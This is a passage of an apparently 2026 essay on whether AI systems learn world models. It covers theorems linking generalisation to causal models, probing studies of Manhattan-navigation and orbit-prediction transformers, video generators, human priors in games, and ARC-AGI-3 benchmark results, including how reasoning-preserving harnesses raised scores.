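The 2024 theorem assumes that the system knows which shift has occurred, while a real system often has to find out. Richens and Everitt reply that knowing the shift only makes the task easier. A system that copes without this information could also cope with it, by ignoring it, so it must have learned at least as much about the causes.

The reply is correct, but it applies only to systems that can do well without the information, and often no system can. In the example of the light, a system without the value of q or any other clues must make the same guess whether somebody always forces the light off or never does, so it cannot do well in both cases. It would need evidence about what had changed to meet the bound.

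*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that have to gather this evidence themselves. It proves that if two versions of an environment require different actions in the same place, a system that does well in both must have a different memory at that place in each version.

They tested this in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The system knows which arm it should reach, but in half the cases the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped. It can find out whether they are swapped only by trying one. After training, a network without memory succeeded 19% of the time, less often than if it had picked an arm at random and stuck to it. Networks with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time, and a network without memory that was given the answer always succeeded.

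Yamin and colleagues then used a linear probe to read from each network's activations whether the controls were swapped. When the networks first reached the fork, the probe did no better than chance. When they came back after trying an arm, it was right at least 97% of the time for the networks with memory and remained at chance for the one without. The networks with memory had evidently inferred the shift and stored it, though they only had to tell two possibilities apart.

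Designers can also build this ability in. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a method for planning with a causal model when the shift is unknown. The method tracks the probability of each combination of state and shift.

### Systems that fall short of the bound

No real system does nearly as well as possible after every intervention on every variable, and Richens and Everitt acknowledge that their theorem's condition is demanding. They expect a system that handles fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but the theorem does not prove this.

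Some later work relaxes the condition. Nayebi's theorems need only a low average regret, so they still apply to a system that fails badly at some tasks. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated system that broke their assumptions. The system had learned from recordings of random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and five actions, and it failed completely at some goals of every length they tested. The model they recovered from it was still fairly accurate on average, and the model's error shrank as the system learned to handle longer goals.

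These results still depend on a wide range of tests. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when a system does not meet the bound over a given set of goals, another model of the environment can fit its behaviour equally well. It also argues that general-purpose systems are usually close to perfect only at points where the right choice is critical. An observer could then recover the parts of the model that matter at those points, but not the rest. These partial models resemble the "local" world models that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expected to find in general-purpose networks.

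For a real system, the theorems are therefore most useful for concluding that if its causal model is wrong, it must handle some shift or goal badly. They don't establish whether the system will ever encounter that shift or goal, and the next section describes networks that predict well with a wrong model.

### Who chooses the variables

These proofs all assume a world already divided into variables or states. In the 2024 theorem, the observer knows what the variables are and describes each shift as a change to one or more of them. In the theorem about goals, the observer has a list of states. The resulting model uses the same variables or states, so the proofs cannot show that a system divides the world into objects or agents.

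The balls and cups on a robot's table could be arranged in 20 ways, numbered as states 1 to 20. A full transition model would give the probability of moving from state 7 to state 12 after a push. It could be perfectly accurate without representing that states 7 and 12 contain the same cup in different places.

The conclusion depends on which variables the observer chooses. If they included the position of a cup and what a person wanted, a system that coped with changes to both would have to represent how each affected the outcome. But the recovered model would then contain objects and goals because the observer had chosen them as variables.

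Nayebi's work goes a little further, since it concerns what two different systems must have in common. If both do almost perfectly on the same bets and keep no unnecessary distinctions in memory, their memory states must be the same except for how they are labelled. Both systems would distinguish a hidden ball from no ball if some bet depended on it. They might still store the difference in different forms, and neither would need to treat the ball as the same kind of thing as the cup.

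## Accurate prediction without the right model

The theorems imply that a system with a wrong causal model must handle some change or goal badly, but its predictions may be nearly perfect until it faces that change or goal. Researchers have looked for networks that predict well with a wrong model in small worlds where the right model is known exactly, such as the streets of Manhattan and the orbits of planets.

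### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions through Manhattan without showing them a map. Each training example listed a starting intersection, a destination and the turns of a route between them, written as compass directions. The start and end points came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 91 million random walks from the start to the destination.

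Both networks almost always predicted a turn that the streets allowed. The first also found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, though. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, yet it knows nothing about the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised two tests that look further ahead:

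- Compression: if two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two routes lead to different situations, the network should accept the continuations that are possible in one but not in the other.

They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The streets stayed the same, so the network only had to find a route from its new position.

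| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Compression score (perfect = 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (perfect = 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

Finally, they collected routes from the random-walk network and drew the streets that its turns would require. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. When the researchers corrupted turns at random in correct routes, at the network's own error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the real street map.

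### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. Given an intersection and a legal move, probes identified the next intersection in 89% of cases.

They also showed that the network uses this information. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they edited the activations to encode a different intersection, also one move away but in another direction. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then output the correct move for that intersection. Edits towards random intersections produced that move only 8% of the time.

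The bad routes came from the network losing track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activations, and the pattern for the true position is normally the strongest. That pattern weakens when a ride has already lasted 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. Such late positions made up 0.1% of positions in rides like the training ones, compared with 5.4% in the test. Strengthening the correct pattern after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The comparison with randomly corrupted routes could not rule out this explanation, because these errors are not random.

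The impossible map therefore showed the network's mistakes, and the network's own map was much better. But this defence doesn't apply to the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position to the same standard for only 12.7% of that network's intersections, and probes found the next intersection in only 23.5% of cases. The network found shortest routes almost perfectly despite its poor map, and a few forced turns were enough to reveal the map's flaws.

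The difference probably comes from what the training data covered. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random Othello players make bad moves that champions never would, so their games cover more of the possible moves. Random walks likewise include turns that no efficient route would take. The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a network that also learned to predict its own next internal state. In tests by Beckmann and colleagues, this network lost its place about a sixth as often as the original random-walk network, though this network was also smaller.

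### Kepler's predictions and Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets very accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. But ellipses don't explain why planets move as they do, or help with much besides orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravity does both. It gives the force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r as

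F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also learn something like Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a sequence of positions. On new systems its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

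To find out what else it had learned, they invented the inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described earlier, it does not read activations. It examines how a network extrapolates when it has only a little data about a new task, which depends on the network's inductive bias. The procedure has five steps:

1. Specify the state that the right model would keep track of. For an orbit, this is the planet's relative position and velocity, and the masses.
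2. Invent many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the state. The researchers made 100, each with 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task, which means training it a little further on those examples.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their answers.
5. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar answers across the tasks, and compare the result with an "oracle" that receives the true state directly.

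Suppose a walker moves left and right along a line with five positions, and a network has learned to predict the steps. In a new task, each position has a random label, 0 or 1. If the network keeps track of the walker's position, it should give the same label to any two walks that end at the same position, even if their steps differ.

The orbit network did badly. It often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

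Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment with thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions followed. On one sample the program returned

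F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

and on another

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three further samples gave three more formulas, all equally senseless. From the oracle's predictions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

The formulas themselves mean little, because the program returns one even when the numbers follow no simple law. The comparison with the oracle was also uneven. Positions alone don't reveal the size of the force, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. To make up for this, the researchers gave the network two force values from each test system, but they gave the oracle the masses. The test on our own solar system is fairer, because they scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass, and the network still got the forces wrong.

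### What the probe found in Othello

The same probe gave a puzzling result for Othello, where activation edits had shown that a network can represent the board and use it to choose moves. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart (1 is perfect). An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves had not made the network any better at treating games according to their boards.

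Yet with a larger set of examples, the trained network was much better than the untrained one at learning new facts about the board. It correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained network. It evidently had useful information about the board, even if 100 examples were too few to reveal it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) observes that different tests for a world model can lead to different conclusions.

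Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right moves. The taxi network likewise had similar activations for intersections with the same legal turns. It also had an accurate map, and the grouping helped it avoid illegal turns, since a taxi that mistakes one such intersection for another can still make a legal turn.

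### Seven thousand separate places

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to two choices in its design. The first was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Each token starts with a random vector, so interval 3,500 is initially no more like interval 3,501 than like interval 10. The network has to learn from the data which intervals are neighbours.

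The original network had learned the coordinates only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read them from its token vectors, the best linear fit had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In these vectors, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Newton's law of gravity depends on distance, which a network can hardly calculate without representing where things are.

Using fewer intervals improved the spatial map in simplified experiments. A more direct solution was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, because small errors build up as the network feeds its own predictions back in. Liu and colleagues largely solved that problem by adding random noise to the positions during training, which trained the network to handle slightly wrong inputs.

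The network now predicted well, but it still did not represent forces accurately. The remaining problem was its context, the number of past positions it could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration, which equals the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only the last two positions therefore needs the acceleration and nothing else. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

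The probes found just this difference:

| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force (R² of best linear probe) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse (R² of best linear probe) | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This shows that the original failure came from a particular design, not from a limit of transformers or of neural networks in general. But limiting the context to two positions gave the network part of the answer, because it built in the fact that the past matters only through the present position and velocity. Two positions were also enough only because every simulated sun had the same mass. In the original data the mass varied, so the network would have needed at least a third position to infer it. The evidence also comes from linear probes, without any edits to test whether the network uses the force.

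The network with the longer context made more accurate predictions because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have picked the one that fits ellipses.

On familiar orbits, both approaches predict correctly, but their predictions would differ if a second star drifted into the system. An astronomer who knew Newton's law could add the pull of the new star, while one who knew only that orbits are ellipses would keep predicting the old ellipse. It is unknown whether the network with the short context could use what it has learned in this way. Liu and colleagues speculate that representing forces would help with situations outside the training data.

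### Balls that turn back

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested video generators on situations outside their training data. They trained small generators from scratch on simulated videos of balls that rolled, collided or fell. Each generator was given the first few frames and had to produce the rest. In the simplest case, a ball rolled at a constant speed, and the generator only had to continue the motion at that speed.

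Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the largest generator's average error in the ball's velocity was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring velocity in the videos. Outside that range, the average error was 0.427, and neither larger networks nor 100 times as many videos reliably reduced it.

The errors suggest that the generators were copying the most similar training videos. One generator, trained only on videos of fast balls moving to the right, tended to speed up a slow ball. Another was also trained on mirror images of those videos, and its slow balls sometimes turned round and rolled back. Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the mirror-image videos as the closest match for a slow ball, although no law of motion would make the ball reverse.

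To find out which properties a video generator matches first, Kang and colleagues trained one on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a red square, which turned into a ball in the generated video. This kind of change happened in all 1,400 tests, so the generator matched videos by colour before shape. Tests of other pairs of properties showed that it matched by colour first, then size, velocity and shape. People, by contrast, expect a square to keep its shape whatever its colour.

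The generators did better when a test combined familiar things in new ways. In a more complicated world, each video contained four of eight kinds of object. A generator trained on six combinations of objects produced physically implausible videos for 67% of tests with new combinations, but this fell to 10% after training on 60 combinations. The generators could also handle speeds missing from the training data if the gap was narrow. Varied data can make more situations familiar, even if a network has not learned the law behind them. These generators were tiny by current standards, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best video models of 2026.

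### When simple solutions recover the hidden variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, proved that a network can recover the hidden variables behind its data if it has to solve many tasks and is biased toward simple solutions. In their setup, each hidden variable is either +1 or −1, and the network receives only a scrambled version of the variables. It turns this input into an internal representation, which it uses to calculate the answer to each task.

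They measure how complicated a calculation is by its degree, the largest number of variables it multiplies together. For example, z₁ has degree 1 and z₁z₂ has degree 2.

If there is only one task, calculating the answer directly from the input is never more complicated than first working out a full description of the world, so a bias toward simplicity does not lead a network to build one. With enough tasks, using a shared description can be simpler overall, because the network works it out once and uses it for all of them.

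The network might still settle on the wrong description. Suppose the true variables are z₁ and z₂. A description consisting of z₁ and the product z₁z₂ contains the same information, since multiplying the two gives back z₂. The degree of each task depends on which description the network uses:

| Task | Using z₁ and z₂ | Using z₁ and z₁z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Report z₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Report z₂ | 1 | 2 |
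| Report z₁z₂ | 2 | 1 |

If all three tasks are equally common, the totals are the same and neither description is simpler. If the network has to report z₂ more often than z₁z₂, the description that uses the true variables is simpler. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of both results. When every possible task is equally likely, no description is simpler than another. But if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are even slightly overrepresented, the simplest network recovers those variables, though it may list them in a different order or swap +1 and −1.

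They also proved that this can affect how well a network handles new situations. For some tasks, a network that calculates its answers directly can be perfect on the training data but do worse on the full range of inputs than one that always answers zero. A network that uses the true variables makes no errors on the training data or the full range.

The proof assumes an unlimited number of tasks and a network that finds the simplest solution. It also requires some tasks in which the network must output a hidden variable directly, though the researchers suspect this is often unnecessary. The proof doesn't cover how the hidden variables affect one another, so a network could recover them all without having a causal model.

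The functions a network's units compute also affect which solutions are simple for it. Each unit applies a fixed function to its input, and the usual choices make it hard to represent functions like x² exactly. Zhang and colleagues added units that compute x and x² to a transformer that predicts how balls fly and collide. The original and modified transformers both had almost no error on the training data, but the modified one made smaller errors with new speeds and sizes. Like the two-position context in the orbit experiment, this change made the right solution easier to find than the alternatives.

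### Would people pass?

None of these studies tested people, but other evidence suggests that people would pass some of the tests and fail others. Hardly anyone would do well on the orbit test. Kepler predicted orbits without knowing Newton's law, and as Kang and colleagues note, scientists took centuries to find the laws of motion. Even knowing the law may not be enough. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models a planet's positions and a few values for the size of the force, without saying what the values measured, and asked for the missing values. Newton's law was surely in the models' training data, but their answers were mostly poor. Many people who learned the law at school would probably not recognise it in those numbers either.

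People also make mistakes about everyday motion. Some students drew a curved path for a ball leaving a curved tube, though they had presumably seen thousands of balls roll straight. Like the networks, they could predict familiar scenes correctly with a wrong theory.

People's knowledge of everyday physics carries over to some new questions. For example, a single model of rough simulation predicted people's answers to several different questions about block towers. This resembles the inductive bias probe, because the question changed while the underlying physics stayed the same. Adults who had seen only fast balls would be unlikely to expect a slow rolling ball to turn round.

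The taxi test is harder to judge because the network could not see the streets and had to work out its position from a list of up to 100 turns. A driver who takes a wrong turn can look at a street sign. A fairer comparison would ask taxi drivers to dictate a long route from memory while somebody kept changing their turns. Many would probably lose their place and direct the taxi down a street that doesn't exist, but we wouldn't conclude from this that they had never learned the map.

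## How people and AI systems learn an unfamiliar world

A new video game is a harder test than a forced turn in Manhattan or an unusually slow ball, each of which changes one thing in a world that a network has already learned. In a new game, the player has to find out what the things on the screen are, what each key does and what counts as winning, and most people manage this within minutes.

### A head start

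Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that people who start a new game already see the screen as a set of lasting objects that block, carry and destroy one another. People also take some of these objects to be agents with goals, so they only have to learn which object does what. Lake and colleagues called this early knowledge "start-up software" and did not insist that it was innate.

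Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN, a network that learned a policy from the pixels and the score, practised each Atari game for the equivalent of 38 days, while a professional player practised for two hours. On Frostbite, DQN scored less than a tenth as much as the professional. Later networks came much closer to the professional's score but needed about as much practice as DQN.

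The professional had also spent a lifetime watching things fall and people chase each other, whereas DQN started with random weights. This makes the contest unequal, but it supports Lake and colleagues' argument that people's advantage lies in what they know beforehand. They also noted that someone who has learned Frostbite can immediately aim for the lowest score or try to finish just ahead of a friend. DQN had learned a policy for one goal, so it would have needed new training for each of these.

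### Redrawing a game

Rachit Dubey, Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues tested the explanation in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, which people finished in about two minutes without instructions. They then made versions with the same underlying structure, each of which stopped players from using one kind of prior knowledge. One version replaced the pictures with plain coloured blocks, so nothing looked like a ladder or a key. Another filled the background with similar blocks, so objects no longer stood out. In others, things that behaved alike looked different, or gravity pulled sideways.

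Replacing the objects with coloured blocks, which hid what they were, roughly doubled the time people took. Hiding which parts of the screen were objects, or making similar things look different, slowed people more. With several kinds of cue removed at once, they needed over 20 minutes. A reinforcement-learning network took about as long with the coloured blocks as with the original pictures, because it had no prior knowledge of what objects such as ladders are for.

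So people rely more on picking out objects and assuming that similar ones will behave alike than on recognising a key. Part of the delay may have occurred because the cluttered screens were hard to look at. The experiment also tested knowledge of objects much more thoroughly than knowledge of agents.

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Pedro Tsividis and colleagues describe EMPA, a program that assumes from the start that a game consists of kinds of object, some of which may chase or flee, and rules for what happens when two objects touch. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to find the rules that best explain what has happened so far, tries contacts whose results it can't yet predict, and plans by simulating the game. On 90 simple games it learned about as fast as people did, while standard deep-learning systems needed far more play.

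EMPA shows that knowledge of objects, causes and agents can be enough for fast learning. But it received a list of the objects instead of pixels, and its assumptions closely matched the language the researchers used to write the games. It therefore could not show how a system might acquire this knowledge, or whether a system without it could learn as quickly.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released a set of games that test how trained models learn an unfamiliar world. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 of them. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

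The games' designers tried to assume only the core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants. Objects in the games persist, collide and hide one another, and some pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, or conventions such as green meaning "go". A player who acts at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the easy opening levels. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

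A model's score depends on how many moves it needs. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the model takes a moves, its score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5 out of 15. A model that completes the first three at half the human efficiency and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 0.25, or 10%.

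Ten members of the public tried each game once, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So when ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each game, though any one person might not solve them all. The baseline for each level comes from a middling player among those who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

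The first AI scores were far lower. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested at the launch, scored 0.5%, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%. The models could evidently read the screens, because in one game a harness designed by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. In another game the same harness left it at 0%. The harness's human-written strategy worked for some games but not others, and the model did not compensate where it failed. Slightly later models sometimes won a level by luck. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one recurring failure in which a model beats a level but cannot use its success to work out which actions were right.

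### What the models had forgotten

Part of the problem was memory. Current models write out private reasoning before they act, and the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

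OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarised the record when it grew too long instead of cutting off the beginning. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

This fits Yamin and colleagues' finding that networks needed memory to detect that their controls had been swapped. A system can't learn the rules of a new world if after every step it loses what it has found out.

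On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported much higher scores for OpenAI's next model. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that a model saves, and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved the model's reasoning and summarised long records. The games came from a set that ARC Prize does not publish. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results that the foundation released in December, including a perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra.

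| | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the unpublished games, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The complaint is fair, but the title goes too far, because the model mattered as well as the harness. With the standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. When Sol could keep its reasoning, it still scored only 38.3%, on games that are easier than the unpublished ones.

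More reasoning effort helped Astra mainly when it lacked memory. Going from medium to maximum effort raised its score from 38.6% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but made almost no difference with the adapter. Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

Astra also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but this does not mean it learned more easily in every respect. Only moves count, so a model can write pages of reasoning between them without penalty. People have less reason to limit their moves, since pressing a key takes a moment and often shows them what they want to know. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testers had 90-minute sessions and earned a bonus for each game they solved, which rewarded finishing games rather than using few moves.

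### "Hub q2"

ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote down a game's mechanisms as logical rules and made up a shorthand for keeping track of the situation and planning moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reproduces an example from a game called s5i5, in which a note begins:

L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…

According to ARC Prize, the note records the current level, which way a hub is facing and how long the mechanisms are. Astra also wrote down which controls performed which operations. Together, such notes amount to a transition model, because they describe the state of the game and how each action changes it. Their contents resemble the rules that EMPA inferred, but Astra made up its own shorthand, while EMPA expressed its rules in the language its designers had supplied.

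Other researchers have made models write such descriptions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, present Schema, a harness in which a model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema, compared with 38% with retained reasoning alone. The 95% is somewhat generous, because when a game scored under 80%, Zeng and colleagues replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. They could also study the public games in advance.

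Written rules help weaker models too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open-source model that ran on a single graphics card. The model tested ideas with short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design choices together, so the files alone do not explain the score.

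### People thinking aloud

What people say while they play is the closest human counterpart to these notes. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk continuously as they worked out the public games. They collected 144 completed games from 64 people and compared them with 119 games that language models had completed using Schema and two other harnesses. They catalogued 354 game mechanisms and used GPT-5.6 Sol to mark where each player first understood a mechanism. The researchers checked 100 of these marks by hand and found that 97 were right.

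People described a mechanism only roughly in 50% of their games, compared with 14% of the models' games. In a game called TU93, one player said that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, but didn't specify how far behind it moved. A model that met a patrolling enemy in the same game listed the five rows the enemy visited and worked out that a round trip took eight moves.

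The difference may come from the harnesses as much as from the models. Schema requires a working program, which must specify how far an enemy moves, whereas people speaking aloud may know details that they don't mention. Astra's games were in the dataset but not in this comparison, though Astra's shorthand looks much more like the list of rows than like the plan for a detour.

People and the models were alike in other ways. Both used analogies, people in 26% of their games and the models in 22%. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games and dropped the idea when it did not work, while a model compared another game to peg solitaire. People also recognised 4% of mechanisms before seeing them operate, and the models recognised between 7% and 11%. Prior knowledge therefore seems to help both, as Lake and colleagues would expect, though the models' knowledge includes a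 great many puzzles that people have described.

People were more willing than the models to explore something unfamiliar without a particular hypothesis in mind. Such exploration made up 41% of people's information-seeking actions, compared with 11% of the models'. In both groups, about half of all information-seeking actions tested a hypothesis. Some of the gap in exploration may come from how the actions were classified, because over a third of the models' information-seeking actions combined several purposes.

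When people and models settled on a wrong account of a mechanism, they usually corrected it later. People corrected 11 of 15 such accounts, and the models corrected 451 of 593. Liu and colleagues caution that mistakes are easier to find in the models because their code and notes state their beliefs explicitly. People more often said that they did not understand a rule.

People recognised a mechanism an average of 91 moves after first setting it off, compared with 24 for the models. Liu and colleagues told people to explain their thinking in detail and not to worry about speed, so the figures are a poor guide to how quickly people can learn.

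### Does a model in notes belong to the system?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product writes and uses such models. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

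The same facts also fit the opposite view, that a trained network can acquire what it needs without anyone building in a symbolic system, since nobody gave Astra its shorthand. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize attributes the advance to the model, calling it a "meaningful step change" in how efficiently models learn new environments. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Marcus's point is about what the system computes with, while the other view is about how the system acquired it. If Astra turned out to play equally well without its symbols, that would count against Marcus's view but not the other.

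The notes do well on the conditions set out earlier for a representation. They carry information about the game, they can be wrong, and a player can use them again on later levels. The evidence that Astra uses them is weaker. Its score fell when the harness discarded its reasoning, so it was relying on something it had kept, but not necessarily on the shorthand. It scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", so it did not need long deliberation before each move, though it could presumably still write short notes in its replies. As a more direct test, modelled on the Othello-GPT experiments, a researcher could change the hub's direction in the notes and see whether Astra's next moves suited the false direction. This would be easier than editing activations, since people can read the notes.

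In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes the address of a museum in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. They argued that the address is one of Otto's beliefs, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. By this reasoning, notes that a model writes, keeps and consults throughout a game belong to the combined system of model and harness. This would include Astra's notes if Astra does rely on them.

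What the system has learned about the game depends on both its notes and its network. The network's weights stay fixed during play, so if someone deleted all the notes, it would have to learn the game again from the start. But using a note such as "hub q2" requires finding the hub on the grid and predicting what turning it would do, and that understanding has to be in the network's activations.

The systems also differ in who decided what to write. Astra chose its own shorthand, Schema's designers told their models to write and test a program, and the designers of the Duke harness supplied a strategy that worked for particular games. The more people contribute, the weaker a high score is as evidence of the model's ability to learn.

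### Beyond the grid

Astra's results are strong evidence that a trained system can learn the rules of a new world while acting in it. The network that predicted orbits could use only what it had learned in training, but Astra could investigate the new world, much as Lampinen and colleagues' network learned how to experiment on causal graphs it had never seen. As recently as April, ARC Prize argued that models' reasoning remained tied to the subjects their training covered.

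It is less certain how new the games were to the AI systems. Keeping them secret stops a developer from training on them, but not from generating thousands of similar games and training on those. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used still puzzles. Gemini 3 once named those puzzles' colours correctly when its prompt contained only numbers, which suggests that it had seen such puzzles in training. Partly for this reason, ARC Prize made the unpublished games different from the public ones, but it is unknown how far practice on similar games contributed to the scores of late 2026.

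A model may also earn a high score by learning only enough of the game to win. Lake and colleagues' test, which changes the goal, would reveal more. For example, testers could ask Astra to lose as quickly as possible on a level it has already finished, or to leave the hub pointing left. Liu and colleagues mention WorldTest, a method that separates learning about an environment from using that knowledge in later tasks.

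The games are also unusually easy to describe. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, and every cell has one of 16 exact colours, which the models receive as text, so a short list of symbols can describe such a world completely. The same is not true of a kitchen, where a cup keeps falling while the cook thinks. A model would also first have to see the cup correctly, and even the best models sometimes misperceive steaming mugs. Liu and colleagues recommend games with hidden states, chance events and delayed effects, and worlds too large to describe exactly. A player would then need rough descriptions like the ones people gave.

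Unlike a game, real work isn't divided into levels, and nobody signals when a person has won. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. This is consistent with Marcus's prediction, though an AI system can fall short at a job for many reasons besides a poor model of the world.

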